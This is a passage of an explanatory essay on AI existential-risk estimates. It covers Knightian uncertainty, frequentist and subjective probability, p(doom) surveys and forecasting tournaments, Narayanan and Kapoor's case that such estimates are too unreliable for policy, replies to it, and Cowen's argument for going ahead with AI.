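# Selective appeals to unquantifiable uncertainty in arguments against acting on AI risk

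## What it means to say that a risk cannot be quantified

In debates over artificial intelligence, people appeal selectively to uncertainty when they dismiss one forecast as unknowable while relying on another that is no easier to know. They are most often accused of this in arguments about catastrophic risk. Some writers, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, hold that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to guide policy, and that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates. Critics reply that the same doubt applies to forecasts that AI will bring great benefits, that it will stay safe without special measures, or that speeding it up does no harm. Judging this dispute requires a few ideas from economics and the philosophy of probability.

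### The number in dispute

*Existential Risk* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential risk as one that could end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential for a good future. In the AI debate, this usually means human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition excludes a disaster that kills millions but from which societies recover.

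A person's "p(doom)" is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. The term began as slang, and people use it to mean different things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization among the outcomes people count as "doom", and notes that there is no standard method for calculating the number. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites widely differing estimates, from 99% by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to effectively zero by the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

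Surveys reduce the uncertainty about AI risk a little. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked nearly the same question before the event began, gave a mean of 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between, so the two results do not contradict each other. But a gap this large is a reason to ask what kind of quantity people are reporting when they answer.

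### A die, an election and an event without precedent

Discussions of unquantifiable risk usually start with a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). His first example was a perfect die. Anyone can calculate that the chance of a six is one in six without throwing it. No one can calculate from first principles how many buildings in a town will burn next year, but an insurer can count past fires, and the count works well enough to turn an unpredictable loss into a regular cost. Knight's last example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. The manufacturer makes an estimate, but the situation is so nearly unique that there are too few similar cases to count, and so there is "no valid basis of any kind" for putting it in a class with others.

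Knight proposed the word "risk" for the die and the fires, where the distribution of outcomes is measurable, and "uncertainty" for cases like the factory, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein (2024), in *'We simply do not know'*, gives the modern version, in which people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

A US presidential election falls somewhere between the fires and the factory. Forecasters have polls, economic data and a run of past elections, and they publish precise percentages, but there have been too few elections to show that those percentages are reliable. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) compares a forecaster who calls the winner correctly 75% of the time with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster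 has only a 37.5% chance (0.75 × 0.5) of being ahead. That chance takes 24 elections, or 96 years, to reach 95%. For a forecaster who is right 55% of the time, it takes 2,236 years.

One might hope to get around this by scoring the forecasts for each state, which gives some fifty results per election instead of one. That helps much less than it seems to. Suppose a forecaster makes calls in *N* states over *T* elections, each call has variance σ², and the errors within one election have correlation ρ. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is then

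$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N T} + \frac{\sigma^2 \rho}{T}$$

Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which only more elections can reduce. If the polls miss the same kind of voter everywhere, fifty wrong calls are close to a single mistake. The same problem would arise in validating forecasts of an AI catastrophe against many small AI incidents, if the errors in those forecasts had a common cause.

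An unprecedented event lacks even a short run of past cases. Sunstein borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could be induced to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though hardly anyone would think of acting on that number. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, Farber (2022) classes runaway AI as an unprecedented event whose likelihood is difficult or impossible to quantify.

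In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that advanced AI is worse than Knight's case because nobody can even list the harmful events to which probabilities would attach. By contrast, when a regulator worries that a new drug damages the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often the drug causes it. The argument is stronger for routes to catastrophe than for the end state, since "human extinction" is a clear outcome however it comes about. Carpenter and colleagues do not conclude that analysts should give up. They point out that the US government already asks insurers to estimate their losses from a specific radioactive car bomb in downtown Atlanta, an attack that has never happened, and they propose similar exercises for AI.

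People who cite Knight often omit two of his qualifications. First, he thought measurable and unmeasurable cases differ only in degree, because nothing is wholly unique and one can always form a class by loosening the standard of similarity. Second, he insisted that people facing true uncertainty do form probability judgments and act on them. Knight wrote that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to someone facing a single isolated decision. He doubted that sensible people treat many decisions as isolated, except those that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A gamble with human extinction looks much like that exception. Knight's distinction therefore supports the claim that a p(doom) figure lacks the standing of an insurer's fire tables, but not the claim that one may ignore the possibility of extinction.

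### Frequencies and degrees of belief

Part of the disagreement is about what "probability" means. On a frequency-based view, the probability of an outcome is how often it occurs in some set of cases, which philosophers call the reference class. This view suits fires but gives odd results for single events. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains, a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, held that "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to one person.

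Even where cases exist, someone has to choose which ones to count. The encyclopedia's example is a man's chance of living to 80. He is male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the proportion who reach 80 probably differs among these groups. Frequencies alone cannot determine which group's proportion is his probability.

For AI, the estimate can depend almost entirely on which past years are counted. Under a simple rule due to the mathematician Laplace, an event that has occurred *N* times in a row has a probability of (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2) of occurring again. If the event is a year without an AI catastrophe, counting from 1956, when a summer workshop founded the field, gives 70 safe years and a 1 in 72 chance (about 1.4%) of catastrophe next year. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives four safe years and a 1 in 6 chance. Neither figure is trustworthy. The arithmetic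 is the same in both, so they differ only because of a judgment about which years resemble the next one.

A strict frequentist might refuse to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe and report only that the observed frequency is zero. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn that a company that equates "never observed" with "probability zero" has a reason to collect as little data as possible. They call it "risk hacking" when companies choose whichever interpretation of probability suits them.

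The main alternative treats probability as a degree of belief. A subjective probability measures how strongly a person expects something, whether or not a frequency or a model supports it. The classic definition uses betting. If 30 cents is the price at which you would willingly either buy or sell a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, your probability of rain is 30%. A person's probabilities also have to be consistent with one another. Someone who would pay 60 cents for that bet and another 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't rain would spend $1.20 to collect exactly one dollar, whether or not it rains.

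Bets on the end of the world are a poor way to measure how likely people think it is, because anyone who bet that the world would end could not collect if they won. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), makes this point in a footnote. One can instead ask what price a person would consider fair for such a bet, without any money changing hands, and p(doom) figures are best read as answers to that question.

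The weakness of subjective probability is that consistency is easy to achieve. Yampolskiy's 99% is coherent as long as he puts 1% on the alternative, and a figure near zero can be coherent in the same way. With weather forecasts, one can also check whether it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Nobody can run that check on extinction. A p(doom) figure can therefore be a sincere and useful report of what someone believes and still give other people little information about the world, unless they have some other reason to trust that person's judgment.

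### Ranges in place of single numbers

One response is to stop asking for a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the probability that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might say 0.75, but the evidence is not precise enough to favor 0.75 over 0.75001. The imprecise view instead represents a person's belief with a set of probabilities, which the entry compares to a committee whose members each hold a different number.

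A standard example is an urn that holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in some unknown mix. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3 and should be stated as that whole range.

A probability range for an event also determines the range for the event not happening. If the committee's figures for an AI catastrophe run from 0.1% to 20%, its figures for no catastrophe run from 80% to 99.9%. Someone who says that the probability of catastrophe is completely unknown, anywhere from 0 to 1, is saying the same about the probability of no catastrophe, so they cannot consistently be confident of safety.

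The endpoints of a range also need defending (why 20% and not 30%?), and a wide range may not help anyone decide what to do. Gasiola and colleagues note that a cautious regulator can work from the upper end of a range, and one who wants to avoid needless regulation can work from the lower end. Which end to use is a policy choice that the evidence does not settle. There are also rules for choosing among policies without using any probability.

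### When an appeal to uncertainty is selective

An appeal to uncertainty is selective if the speaker uses a reason for doubt against one claim when the same reason applies equally to another claim that the speaker's conclusion depends on.

Suppose a couple are planning an outdoor wedding ten days from now. The forecast shows rain, and they are thinking of hiring a marquee. An uncle tells them not to bother, because nobody can predict the weather ten days ahead. His doubt counts just as much against the claim that it will stay dry as against the claim that it will rain, and going without a marquee is sensible only if a dry day is likely enough. The blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for concluding "it will be fine" from "we cannot predict this" alone.

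The uncle could have avoided the charge of selectivity by arguing differently. If he had checked thirty years of local records and found rain on that date only twice, he would have based his belief in a dry day on past frequency. The unreliability of ten-day forecasts would not undermine that belief, so the second condition would fail. Or he might think that a marquee isn't worth its price even if it rains. Then his argument doesn't require the day to be dry, and the third condition fails. Most real disputes about selectivity concern one of these two conditions, since it is usually clear from what the speaker wrote whether the first is met.

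In arguments about AI, claim A is usually that a catastrophe is likely enough to justify restrictions. Critics usually name one of three forecasts as claim B:

- AI will bring large benefits, which restrictions would delay or prevent.
- AI will be safe by default, meaning that ordinary development and commercial incentives will keep it safe without special measures.
- Accelerating AI does no harm, or at least none that a slower pace would avoid.

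Different arguments need different forecasts from this list. Someone who opposes a licensing law because it would delay new medicines needs the first, but may not need the second if the medicines would be worth some danger. Someone who says regulators can wait and see needs something like the second, at least for the waiting period. Someone who argues from principle, for instance that a state must justify coercion before using it, may need none of them. The ground for doubt may also not apply equally to every forecast, so it needs checking case by case. Past experience gives some support to a forecast that AI will keep speeding up office work, but there is about as little precedent for AI ending disease as for AI ending humanity.

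Showing that an appeal is selective does not show that the risk is high. Pointing out the uncle's mistake removes his reason for expecting a dry day, but it does not make rain more likely, and the couple still have only the evidence they had before, which may be thin. Similarly, a critic who shows that an opponent of AI regulation relied on an unsupported forecast of safety has not given anyone a reason to believe in catastrophe.

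Unequal standards of proof are not always a mistake. Criminal courts demand far more proof to convict than to acquit, because most people think it worse to punish the innocent than to free the guilty. In environmental law, some advocates favor standards that err toward caution. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, describes a strong version of the precautionary principle that puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and calls for regulation even when no one can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein argues against that version, and can do so because its defenders state the unequal standard openly. The uncle, by contrast, never told the couple that he was applying a stricter test to rain than to sunshine.

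## The argument that AI risk estimates are too unreliable for policy

In their July 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against basing government policy on these estimates. They don't object to p(doom) as an academic exercise, and they think companies may find such forecasts helpful in private decisions. But they argue that a government that limits what people may do owes them a reason they can examine. Their main example is a restriction on open models, whose files anyone can download and run. It would immediately burden the people who benefit from those models, because of a danger that remains speculative.

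They imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years, and say anyone would ask for evidence before acting. In their view, a forecaster asked for evidence about AI can respond in only three ways: point to past cases, deduce the number from a theory, or ask the doubter to trust the forecaster's judgment. They argue that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

### Past cases, theory and judgment

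Narayanan and Kapoor, like Knight, treat the availability of a reference class as a matter of degree. A car insurer can use past accidents, and can tolerate it if another reasonable choice of drivers to count would shift the estimate by 20%. No country had left the euro by 2015, but a forecaster could still class a Greek exit with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They seem right about the numbers, since nobody can use the extinction of other species to choose between 3% and 0.03%, though it may be a reason to take the possibility seriously.

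Their example of a successful theory, asteroid impact, shows that they do not reject every estimate of an unprecedented event. No one has recorded an impact large enough to threaten civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones. They can model how the frequency of impacts depends on their energy, and so extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. To get a probability, they combine this model with an estimate of how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin global agriculture, which they base on data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics.

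Nothing comparable exists for AI. Several forecasts of how much computing power human-level AI would need are based on the assumption that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain, and on further assumptions about how many a brain performs. Even if these assumptions were right, they would only help predict when such a system might arrive, not whether anyone could control it.

A reader's comment beneath the essay adds another difference between asteroid and AI risk estimates. An asteroid estimate can leave out human action and give the risk if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of making a good product. A p(doom) figure therefore has to include a guess, usually unstated, about future safety work. A government that wants to know how much a law would reduce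 the risk needs the difference between the risk with the law and the risk without it, which a p(doom) figure doesn't provide.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgment. A doctor may recognize an illness without being able to explain how, and a good record can be a reason to trust such intuitions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in general but argue that intuition needs evidence to draw on. They looked at the reasons participants gave in the most elaborate forecasting exercise on the subject and found few quantitative models. In one scenario, AI cooled the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally killed everyone. In another, it sought resources in space and left Earth alone. Both are conceivable, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that the forecasters had no special knowledge for judging which was more likely.

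### How far apart the estimates are

That exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in particular risks and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of forecasting, mostly of geopolitical events. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and the organizers offered money for doing so, but few changed their minds.

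The median AI expert estimated a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, and the bottom quarter gave numbers that look like zero on the chart. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

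A hundredfold difference in a risk estimate matters greatly when people multiply probabilities by consequences. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. The first figure could justify stopping AI development. Some people also count the future lives that extinction would prevent, which makes even a tiny probability outweigh everything else. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of eternal reward is enough reason to believe in God.

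Newer surveys give little sign that the disagreement has shrunk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reused the answers that AI researchers gave Grace and colleagues in 2023. Their median was 5%, but the answers ranged from 0% to 70% even with the most extreme tenth left out. Even people who work on the problem full time disagree. In a February 2026 survey before a summit for leaders in the field, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%.

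The wording of a question can affect estimates more than who answers it. The tournament's organizers also asked members of the public how likely human extinction from any cause was by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they asked for a percentage, but 1 in 30 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which contains the latest large panel survey (May and June 2026), suggests that some of the disagreement comes from different expectations about AI progress. The survey asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. In the 2022 tournament, which did not specify the pace of progress, the medians for a catastrophe of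 that size were 12% among AI experts and about 2% among superforecasters. Two people could therefore agree about the dangers of any given AI system and still give very different overall estimates because they expect different systems.

The same survey asked about the probability of an event by 2050 in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The two groups disagreed widely about extreme outcomes, but their medians for this event were close, at 70% for the superforecasters and 62% for the experts.

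Kauk's main finding is a reason not to treat agreement between forecasts as evidence that they are reliable. He put the 2023 question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers varied about a fifth as much as the researchers' did. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks they are probably repeating published figures from their training data. If human forecasters agreed for the same reason, their agreement would not make their forecasts more reliable.

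### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that trusting the forecasters with the best records cannot resolve such large differences between estimates.

Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and always reports it. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G reports 1% for an event whose real chance is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each forecast gets a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If an event happens, a forecast of 90% scores ln 0.9, or about −0.1, and a forecast of 1% scores about −4.6. How many forecasts would it take before F has a 95% chance of having a higher total score than G?

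Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is on the order of a hundred million, and they conclude that nobody can detect a systematic overestimate of rare risks. Their arithmetic is correct for the case they describe, and including the constants they omit would raise the figure. But their example assumes that F and G forecast *different* sets of events, and that assumption accounts for nearly all of the hundred million.

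Some questions are simply harder than others. An event with a true probability of 50% costs even a perfect forecaster 0.69 points, while one with a true probability of 99% usually costs about 0.01. When F and G answer different questions, luck in which questions they get drowns out G's tiny errors. When they answer the same questions, that luck affects both equally and drops out of the comparison. On 99 questions in 100 they give identical answers, so the difference between their scores is exactly zero. Only events with a true probability *p* below 1% separate them, and on those F's lead is

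$$D=\begin{cases}\ln\dfrac{p}{0.01} & \text{if the event happens}\\[2ex] \ln\dfrac{1-p}{0.99} & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Take an event with a true probability of 0.2%. It almost always fails to happen, and F then gains about 0.008. Once in 500 times it does happen, and F loses about 1.6. On average F gains about 0.005 per question. Averaged over all values of *p* between 0 and 1%, F's lead has a mean μ of about 0.0025 and a variance σ² of about 0.0025 as well. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead after *N* such questions, the expected lead *N*μ must be 1.645 times its standard deviation σ√*N*, which gives

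$$N=\frac{1.645^2\,\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\approx\frac{2.71\times 0.0025}{0.0025^2}\approx 1{,}100$$

So about 1,100 questions are enough if all of them concern events with a true probability below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one question in a hundred is informative, and about 100,000 are needed. These figures are slightly too low because they assume that the total follows a bell curve, when a few rare events produce most of the variation. An exact count gives about 1,400 and 140,000. The drop is even larger for the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor put the requirement at about a trillion forecasts on different questions, while the bell-curve approximation gives about 80,000 on the same questions.

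A simpler check requires no rival forecaster. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, something is probably wrong, because accurate estimates would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). An overall score can hide this mistake, but checking the forecaster's low estimates separately reveals it.

Overestimating rare events is therefore detectable, but only with hundreds of resolved questions that resemble the one in dispute. Even if a forecaster proved good at judging the odds of coups, bank failures and volcanic eruptions, we would not know whether that skill carries over to judging the odds of losing control of a superintelligent machine. No extinction question has resolved "yes", and questions about 2100 will resolve too late to test today's forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is about reference classes, and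 their figure of a hundred million does not support it.

The tournament provides some evidence on whether skill transfers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored 38 short-term questions out of the tournament's 172. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Accuracy did not correlate significantly with beliefs about existential risk, so picking the best short-term forecasters would not favor either the high or the low estimates. Thirty-eight questions is a small sample, and the organizers call this evidence limited.

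On AI in particular, superforecasters did worse than domain experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%. Across that contest and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that anyone who trusts these risk estimates should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones, because trained forecasters tend to beat specialists. The results weaken that reason for preferring the lower estimates, though they don't show that the experts are right about extinction.

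### Reasons to suspect that the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, they say, and someone who thinks AI is that powerful will naturally see a serious chance of it going badly. In the AI safety community, they say, a high p(doom) has become a way to signal commitment. They also see a large overlap between forecasters and the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good and has long worried about existential risk.

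These are reasonable grounds for suspecting bias, but they don't establish how large it is. Selection can also bias estimates downward, since someone who thought AI was too dangerous to build might stay out of the field. The forecasters in the tournament underestimated AI progress, which may have kept their risk estimates too low. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that there are reasons for underestimation, but set them aside because they place the burden of evidence on those who want restrictions.

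Their argument from incentives is weaker. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a forecaster who has only a range in mind should report its higher end. They explain more accurately in a footnote that the score rewards reporting the average of the range. Suppose a forecaster thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure. The middle value is 0.1%, but the average is about 3.4%. The average isn't inflated, because if the three figures were the chances of drawing a marked card from three decks, and the forecaster picked a deck at random, the chance of drawing a marked card would be about 3.4%. A wide range that includes some high values therefore justifies a fairly high single number, provided that the weight given to the high values is justified.

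A better reason for worry is that the tournament rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers to its long-run questions. The organizers did this because they could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners. The method works if extra effort brings everyone closer to the truth, but if there is little evidence to find, the easiest way to predict others' answers is to adjust the last published median slightly. Estimates could then converge from one tournament to the next without anyone learning anything.

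On the resolved questions, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But taking the median does not remove errors that all the forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a shared bias.

### Four claims that readers run together

Readers often conflate four claims, each of which needs its own evidence, when they summarize the essay as saying that nobody can know the probability of an AI catastrophe, so we shouldn't worry about it.

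| Claim | Does the essay make it? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe has no probability | No | A defense of probabilities for single events |
| Current estimates are unreliable | Yes, this is the central claim | A tested model, or a good record on similar events |
| The estimates cannot justify coercion to the public | Yes | Reasons that doubters could accept, or a different view of what governments owe them |
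| The risk is low | Not as a conclusion, though some remarks suggest it | Evidence of danger |

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly decline to make the first claim, and they say they largely agree with Scott Alexander's defense of giving probabilities to unique events. They call their objection empirical and allow that better evidence could in theory answer it, though they don't expect this soon. Replying that a degree of belief is a perfectly good probability therefore doesn't answer their objection.

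Narayanan and Kapoor make a political claim about coercion, writing that a state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a forecaster had been right about everything for fifty years but refused to explain how, her numbers would be reliable, but a government that banned open models because of them would still owe the public a reason. A company might sensibly act on a rough guess, because it is deciding about its own affairs. Narayanan and Kapoor think it matters less whether every reasonable person accepts the forecast when the measures are milder, such as preparing for job losses.

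This part of their argument depends on a view about government that many people reject, and better forecasts would not settle the disagreement. A voter might think that a state's first duty is to prevent disasters, and that it may act on the best available guess when a disaster would be irreversible.

They never argue that the risk is low. They say that the superforecasters' numbers "may be vast overestimates" and that "we just can't know for sure". But other remarks show that they lean that way. When Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call optimistic. They strongly disagree with the substance of the Center for AI Safety's Statement on AI Risk, a 2023 declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.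 They end by predicting that restrictions on AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. Their case against the estimates doesn't support that prediction, which needs its own evidence. Their practical advice, that governments choose policies that help across a range of risk levels, doesn't depend on the prediction.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they agreed with that forecast in a full sense, they would accept that managing the transition safely should be a global priority. They did not agree because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they consider a poor guide to what AI can do in the world. Their dismissal of urgency therefore rests partly on a view about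 AI capabilities, which people can check as the systems improve.

### Hickman's defense of using numbers

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus who had worked for the institute behind the tournament, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer language. When Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "negligible", a reader cannot tell whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. She cited a test in which 23 NATO officers assigned widely different probabilities to the same vague phrases.

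She also argues that forecasters can be useful without a clear reference class. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but it still helps to ask how much a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would raise the chance that they would be used again. Her best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In the winter before it, Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera ran articles predicting that Russia would not invade, while President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". The combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, 2022. Russia invaded on February 24. Anyone following the forecast could see the danger growing, which was hard to do from the headlines.

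Another of Hickman's examples supports her more than she seems to have noticed. She imagines someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, she suggests, this person might raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. Those numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe afterwards already gives one in 100,000, ten times the person's stated total. To be consistent, their estimate after the attack could be at most one in 10,000. Nobody would have spotted the problem if the person had only called a catastrophe "very unlikely" and said the attack would make them "more worried".

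Hickman makes a strong case against the view that nobody should assign probabilities to unprecedented events, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold that view. They also accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, so the Ukraine example doesn't count against them, and a single success at 70% is weak evidence even there. Hickman says that the exact distribution of p(doom) figures matters less to policymakers than the warning signs forecasters identify, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise favor forecasts of AI milestones. The two sides come closest to a real disagreement over track records. Hickman suggests trusting people who consistently predict AI progress well and discounting those whom it keeps surprising. That is sensible for the next few years of AI development, but the tournament has so far found no link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about extinction.

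She also says little about public justification. Even if an estimate is useful because it helps two analysts find the source of their disagreement, it may be a poor reason to give a company whose product the government wants to ban.

### Attempts to build a risk model

A more direct answer would be to supply the missing theory. Engineers faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors, which had too short a history for them to estimate the chance of a meltdown by counting past ones. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that treated a meltdown as a combination of smaller failures. It used fault trees, in which the analyst starts from the disaster and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. In a simple example, a reactor overheats only if two pumps both fail, and each fails once in 100 trials. If they fail independently,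 the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If they also share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 trials, the chance rises to about 1 in 900. The method works because engineers can test pumps and know what the parts are and how they connect.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose adapting such methods to AI. They divide the work into building scenarios, which trace each step from a source of danger to a harm, and estimating how likely and how severe each step is. They find that most published work does only part of this. Developers measure what their models can do, such as whether a model can help someone write malicious software, but a risk estimate also depends on who would want to use the model this way, what they would attack and whether the attack would succeed.

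*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current method. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nevertheless directs developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods, without defining them. Classical methods assume that engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, but a general-purpose AI can fail in ways that no one has listed. In one adaptation the paper describes, assessors follow a structured search for hazards and produce a band of risk levels instead of a single probability. Another approach uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. Analysts can update these when new test results or incidents come in.

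Many of the inputs to such a model still come from expert judgment, and small disagreements multiply. Suppose that a catastrophe requires five steps, and that experts put the chance of each step, given the ones before it, between 10% and 50%. The chance of all five then lies between 0.001% and about 3%, a factor of more than 3,000. The model shows which steps the experts disagree about, and some of those may be testable, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so a guess remains however careful the work.

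These efforts are also limited in range. Jackson and colleagues concentrate on people misusing AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on parts of the problem of losing control. Analysts can check a model of AI-assisted cybercrime against actual crimes and correct it every year. They will never be able to check a model of human extinction that way, though they might be able to check some of its early steps. Such a model may be more immediately useful for meeting the demand for public reasons. A legislator who reads a chain of five steps can ask which of them is doubtful and what evidence there is for it, instead of having only a figure of "10%" to believe or not.

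## How an argument from ignorance arrives at a recommendation

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the weakness of AI risk estimates that governments should not use them to justify coercion. In a March 2023 essay on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen began with a similar doubt and reached a bolder conclusion, that America should "take the plunge" and go ahead with AI. Uncertainty about the outcome supports going ahead no better than it supports stopping, so the argument needs another premise to support Cowen's advice. His essay contains several possible premises, and the best-known reply to it overlooked the strongest one.

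### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen thinks nearly all living Americans have spent their lives "outside of history", because their country's dominance kept them fairly safe and technology did not change radically. He expects AI to bring radical technological change, and he thinks the safety that came from American dominance may be ending too.

Cowen's main comparison is with the printing press. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and may have contributed to Europe's wars of religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had much idea of what was coming. Still, Cowen says, anyone replaying history would choose to have the press. He says the same of fire, although an early critic could reasonably have warned that it might burn everything down. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI. In his view, no one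 can foresee its medium-term or long-term effects, "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", and existential risk is a "distant possibility" like every other imaginable future.

He also explains that thoughtful people frighten themselves because it is easier to describe how a society could be destroyed than how a complicated future one would hold together. People who reason about the future from a blank slate therefore grow more pessimistic the longer they go on. That is a fair reason to give less weight to a vivid story of doom, but it doesn't establish how much less.

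Cowen then imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that the old stability will end anyway. "Ongoing stasis" is not an option, so people should ask whether they will "at least get something" in return. With AI they might get cheap intelligence, help against other existential risks and a longer period of American leadership. He argues that China would build the technology if America waited, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. He does support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant program, Emergent Ventures.

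Cowen takes an agnostic position but makes several forecasts. He expects stability to end soon, China to press on and diplomacy to fail. He also forecasts the long-term effects of radical technology, which he says no one is good at predicting, when he writes that in the upheaval it brings, "the good will considerably outweigh the bad".

He could reply that one can know the overall outcome without knowing the details. A casino can't predict a single spin of the roulette wheel, but it knows it will make money over a year. However, the casino knows this because it knows the odds on the wheel. For AI, the history of earlier technologies would have to take the place of those odds, so the reply depends on how good a guide to AI that history is.

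### Alexander's three reconstructions

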